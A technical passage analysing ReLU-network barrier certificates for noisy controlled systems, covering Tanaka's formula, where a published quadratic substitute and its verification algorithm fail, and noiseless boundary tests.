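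For the absolute value of Brownian motion, |W|, the formula gives a rate of zero everywhere except at W = 0. Yet when W starts at zero, the average of |W| grows as √(2t/π), as in the earlier example of a corner.

A safety proof that ignores the creases can be badly wrong. In the balancing example, the controller u = −x cancels the drift and leaves only noise, and the state stays in D for 10 time units with probability 0.32. Now take the tent-shaped function B = 0.9 − |x|, which a ReLU network with two neurons represents exactly. The formula gives AB = 0 away from the peak, so the barrier condition appears to hold for every k > 0. The bound from the centre would then be e^(−kT) with k as small as we like, which would put the probability of safety arbitrarily close to 1 over any finite horizon T.

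### Local time and Tanaka's formula

The missing quantity is the local time, which measures how much a noisy path visits a given level. For Brownian motion, the local time at zero is the time the path has spent within ε of zero, divided by 2ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. For a general noisy input z, we weight the time by the squared strength of the noise in z. Local time never decreases, and it grows only when the path is at that level. Those moments have total length zero, so an ordinary rate of change cannot describe the growth.

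Tanaka's formula adds local time to the chain rule. If L is the local time of z at zero, then

|z(t)| = |z(0)| + ∫ sgn(z) dz + L(t)

max(z(t), 0) = max(z(0), 0) + ∫ 1(z > 0) dz + ½L(t)

where sgn(z) is the sign of z, and 1(z > 0) is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to a network with one hidden layer,

B(x) = b₀ + Σ wⱼ max(zⱼ, 0), with zⱼ = aⱼ·x + bⱼ

Each neuron then adds ½wⱼLⱼ to B, so noise at the neuron's crease raises B on average if the output weight wⱼ is positive (the crease is a valley) and lowers it if wⱼ is negative (the crease is a ridge).

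If D is bounded and B is positive somewhere in it, B must have ridges, because it has to fall from its maximum to zero and a piecewise linear function can do this only by bending downwards. If the state starts on a ridge that the noise crosses, the average of B falls over a short time t by an amount proportional to √t, while any finite control can raise it only by an amount proportional to t. No controller can therefore satisfy the barrier condition for B itself, so a proof needs a smooth substitute.

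### The substitute for one hidden layer

Zhang and colleagues solve the formula for |z| for the local time and insert the result into the formula for max(z, 0). The integrals then combine, because 1(z > 0) − ½ sgn(z) equals ½ on both sides of the crease. What remains is the elementary identity max(z, 0) = ½(z + |z|), so the construction could start there:

B = b₀ + ½ Σ wⱼzⱼ + ½ Σ wⱼ|zⱼ|

Only the last sum has creases. To remove them, the method assumes that each input satisfies |zⱼ| ≤ Rⱼ everywhere in D. It follows that |zⱼ| ≥ zⱼ²/Rⱼ, and the method replaces B with

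B̃ = b₀ + ½ Σ wⱼzⱼ − ½ Σ (|wⱼ|/Rⱼ) zⱼ²

B̃ is a quadratic function of the state, so the ordinary generator applies. With F = f + gu for the drift,

AB̃ = ½ Σ wⱼ aⱼ·F − ½ Σ (|wⱼ|/Rⱼ)(2zⱼ aⱼ·F + ‖Vᵀaⱼ‖²)

The controller must satisfy AB̃ + kB̃ ≥ 0. Let D̃ be the set where B̃ ≥ 0, and let c be the largest value of B̃ on D̃. If the system starts at a point x₀ in both D and D̃, the probability of staying in D is at least (B̃(x₀)/c)e^(−kT) by the theorem, with its exponent corrected as before.

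The printed generator contains only half of the noise term ‖Vᵀaⱼ‖², which makes the condition too weak. For the tent, B̃ = 0.9 − x²/0.9, a multiple of the usual parabola. Under the printed formula, k = 1/18 would suffice instead of 1/9, and the guaranteed probability from the centre over 10 time units would be 0.57. A controller that only just meets the printed condition pushes inwards less than the one in the earlier table, so its actual probability is below 0.40.

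### Where the lower bound fails

The theorem relies on B̃ ≤ B throughout D, which is false when output weights are negative. Multiplying |z| ≥ z²/R by a negative weight reverses the inequality, so the substitute is larger than the neuron's true contribution. For the tent, B̃ is above B everywhere between the edges and the peak, but this causes no problem in that example because D̃ and D happen to be the same interval.

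A lopsided tent is less fortunate. Let B be 1 + x for x < 0 and 1 − 2x for x ≥ 0, so that D runs from −1 to 0.5 and R = 1 works for both neurons. Then

B̃ = 1 − 0.5x − 1.5x²

and D̃ runs from −1 to 0.67, beyond the edge of D. Near x = 0.5 the theorem promises a probability of about 0.36 of staying in D over a short time. For a start close enough to that edge, noise carries the state out almost at once under any bounded control.

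One repair uses a different inequality for negative weights. For any ρ > 0,

|z| ≤ (z² + ρ²)/(2ρ)

because (|z| − ρ)² is never negative. With ρ = 0.9, the symmetric tent becomes (0.81 − x²)/1.8, which lies below B and has the same D. It is the parabola of the balancing example divided by 1.8, so it needs k ≥ 1/9 and a control limit of 0.95, as before. For the lopsided tent, ρ = 0.5 gives a set from −0.83 to 0.5, which is inside D at the cost of some states on the left.

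A simpler repair is to check that D̃ itself lies inside the safe set. Then B̃ is a smooth barrier function, and the proof no longer requires any relation between B̃ and B. But the guarantee then doesn't depend on the ReLU network, so a designer might as well train a quadratic function directly.

### How much the substitute gives away

For positive weights, the printed bound is true but very loose. At z = R the neuron contributes wR to B and nothing to B̃, and at z = −R it contributes nothing to B and −wR to B̃. We could keep the positive sign and use ½w(z + z²/R), which is exact at z = ±R and off by at most wR/8 in between.

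The greater loss is in the shape of the safe region. However many neurons the network has, the printed B̃ is a single concave quadratic, so D̃ is convex and cannot surround an obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' vehicle example, a convex set that avoids the pedestrian covers at most 45.5% of the safe states. The reported coverage for ReLU networks averaged 45.7% over five training runs, so it probably describes D, not the smaller set for which the theorem gives a positive probability.

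Any smooth function that lies below B on D could replace the quadratic, but a closer fit is not always better. For the tent, 0.9 − √(x² + ε²) approaches B as ε shrinks, but its peak becomes sharper. The condition at the peak requires k ≥ s²/(2ε(0.9 − ε)), a bound of 0.22 for ε = 0.45 and 5.1 for ε = 0.01, while the parabola needs only 0.11. A tent is a poor shape for a noisy system, so a closer fit to it makes the guarantee worse.

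### Checking region by region

Zhang and colleagues call a ReLU function valid if D lies inside the safe set and, at every state in D̃, some allowed control satisfies the condition on B̃. They check correctness by listing the regions that intersect D and examining each one.

An activated set, the neurons whose inputs are positive, identifies each region. The search starts from a known state inside D. For each region, a linear program tests whether the region contains a state with B ≥ 0. For each neuron, another linear program tests whether such a state exists where that neuron's input is zero. If one does, the search switches the neuron on or off and queues the neighbouring region.

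With M neurons, this takes M + 1 linear programs per region. Sixteen neurons have 65,536 on-off patterns, but 16 lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions, and 16 planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 697. The whole verification took 0.6 seconds for the Darboux system and 3.1 seconds for the vehicle, with 16 hidden neurons each. The proof that the search is complete assumes that D is connected, so the search can miss a component of D if it is not.

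On each region, the correctness test minimizes h, as it does for smooth functions, but all the constraints, which describe the region and B ≥ 0, are linear.

For feasibility, write λ and ξ for the two parts of the condition on B̃, as in the smooth case. (The printed ξ omits the term kB̃. Without it, any B̃ whose peak the noise lowers would fail.) The algorithm tries three tests in order of cost:

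1. If ξ ≥ 0 throughout the region's part of D̃, the control u = 0 is enough, provided that it is allowed.
2. If ξ ≥ 0 wherever λ = 0, some control works when controls are unlimited.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm solves the full program with Farkas multipliers.

The algorithm stops as soon as one test passes, which is unsafe when controls are limited. In the balancing example with the parabola, k = 1 and |u| ≤ 0.9, the test with u = 0 fails and the test at λ = 0 passes with a value of 0.72. The algorithm would accept the function, although no allowed control works at x = 0.9. With limited controls, the algorithm has to run the program with multipliers whenever the test with u = 0 fails.

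The search over regions is also unnecessary for feasibility. B̃ has the same quadratic formula in every region, so a single search over D̃ is enough, though Zhang and colleagues describe B̃ as piecewise linear.

### More hidden layers

Zhang and colleagues leave networks with several hidden layers as an open problem. Tanaka's formula still applies, but the input to a second-layer neuron contains the first layer's local times, which are switched on and off as the second-layer neuron changes state. Replacing |z| with a quadratic also no longer removes every crease, because z itself now has creases.

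One could bound the network one layer at a time. A lower bound on B would need upper bounds on some first-layer neurons and lower bounds on others, depending on the signs of the later weights. With quadratic bounds, the degree doubles at each layer, so three layers would give a polynomial of degree 8. The errors would also accumulate across layers. It may be easier to train a smooth network from the start, since solvers for smooth networks already handle several layers.

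### Exact tests without noise

Without noise, creases are a much smaller problem. The state moves a distance proportional to dt, so the slopes of the adjoining regions determine how fast B changes. Only the boundary of D matters for keeping the state inside.

In 2023, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues gave a necessary and sufficient condition, which *SEEV* then used in training. At every boundary point of D, some allowed control must move the state in a direction that lies in the Bouligand tangent cone, the set of directions that keep the state in D to first order. Inside a linear region the cone is a half-space, while at a crease it is a union of pieces from the regions that meet there.

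*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) identifies two drawbacks of this approach. The verifier has to examine the combinations of boundary regions that intersect, and the number of these combinations can grow exponentially. The condition also contains strict inequalities, which an optimization problem cannot encode exactly. The verifier therefore checks a stronger condition, and a function that fails it may still be valid.

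For systems without control inputs, Ren and colleagues prove that the creases need no separate check. Let wᵢ be the slope of B on region i. The state never leaves D if and only if wᵢ·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state of every region that contains a full-dimensional piece of the boundary. This is enough because, by continuity, an inequality that holds along two adjoining faces also holds for both slopes where the faces meet. Their algorithm finds one such region, follows the boundary through neighbouring regions, and either proves that the state stays in D or returns a violation. The theorem assumes that B = 0 exactly on the boundary of D and that D has no isolated points or thin strands.

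Controls break the continuity argument, since adjoining faces may need different controls. Suppose that D is the quadrant x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, and that

dx₁/dt = u − 1, dx₂/dt = −u − 1, with |u| ≤ 1

The control u = 1 works on the face x₁ = 0, and u = −1 works on the face x₂ = 0. No control works at the corner, because x₁ + x₂ falls at rate 2 under every control. A verifier for a controlled system therefore still has to check corners, as the 2023 test does.

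Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, construct such functions for noiseless systems with limited controls. They fix a controller, approximate the resulting system with a piecewise linear one, and find a piecewise linear B by linear programming. They then use Farkas' lemma to check each face of the boundary against the true system. If a face fails, they allow for a larger modelling error nearby and solve again. They also repeat the linear program for several decay rates and take the maximum of the resulting functions, whose D is the union of the individual sets. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, using several decay rates certified larger sets than using one.

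### What noise changes

This kind of boundary test proves nothing about a noisy system. If the drift is zero, wᵢ·f = 0 on every face, so every D passes, yet noise alone carries the state out. The probability of staying inside depends on B throughout D, so a verifier has to account for the interior creases, which do not affect the noiseless tests. The search for linear regions can still be used, but it has to cover all of D, not just the boundary.

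Noise also affects unions and intersections differently. The maximum of two smooth barrier functions, which describes a union, has a valley where they are equal, and noise raises the average there. The exponential bound therefore holds for the maximum, with the larger k and the larger c, if the controller always satisfies the stochastic barrier condition for whichever function is larger, and for both where they are equal. The minimum, which describes an intersection, has a ridge instead, so the argument fails. Samanipour and Poonawala's step of taking a maximum would remain valid under noise if the individual functions were smooth. But the functions from their linear programs are piecewise linear, so each one with a bounded D already has a ridge.
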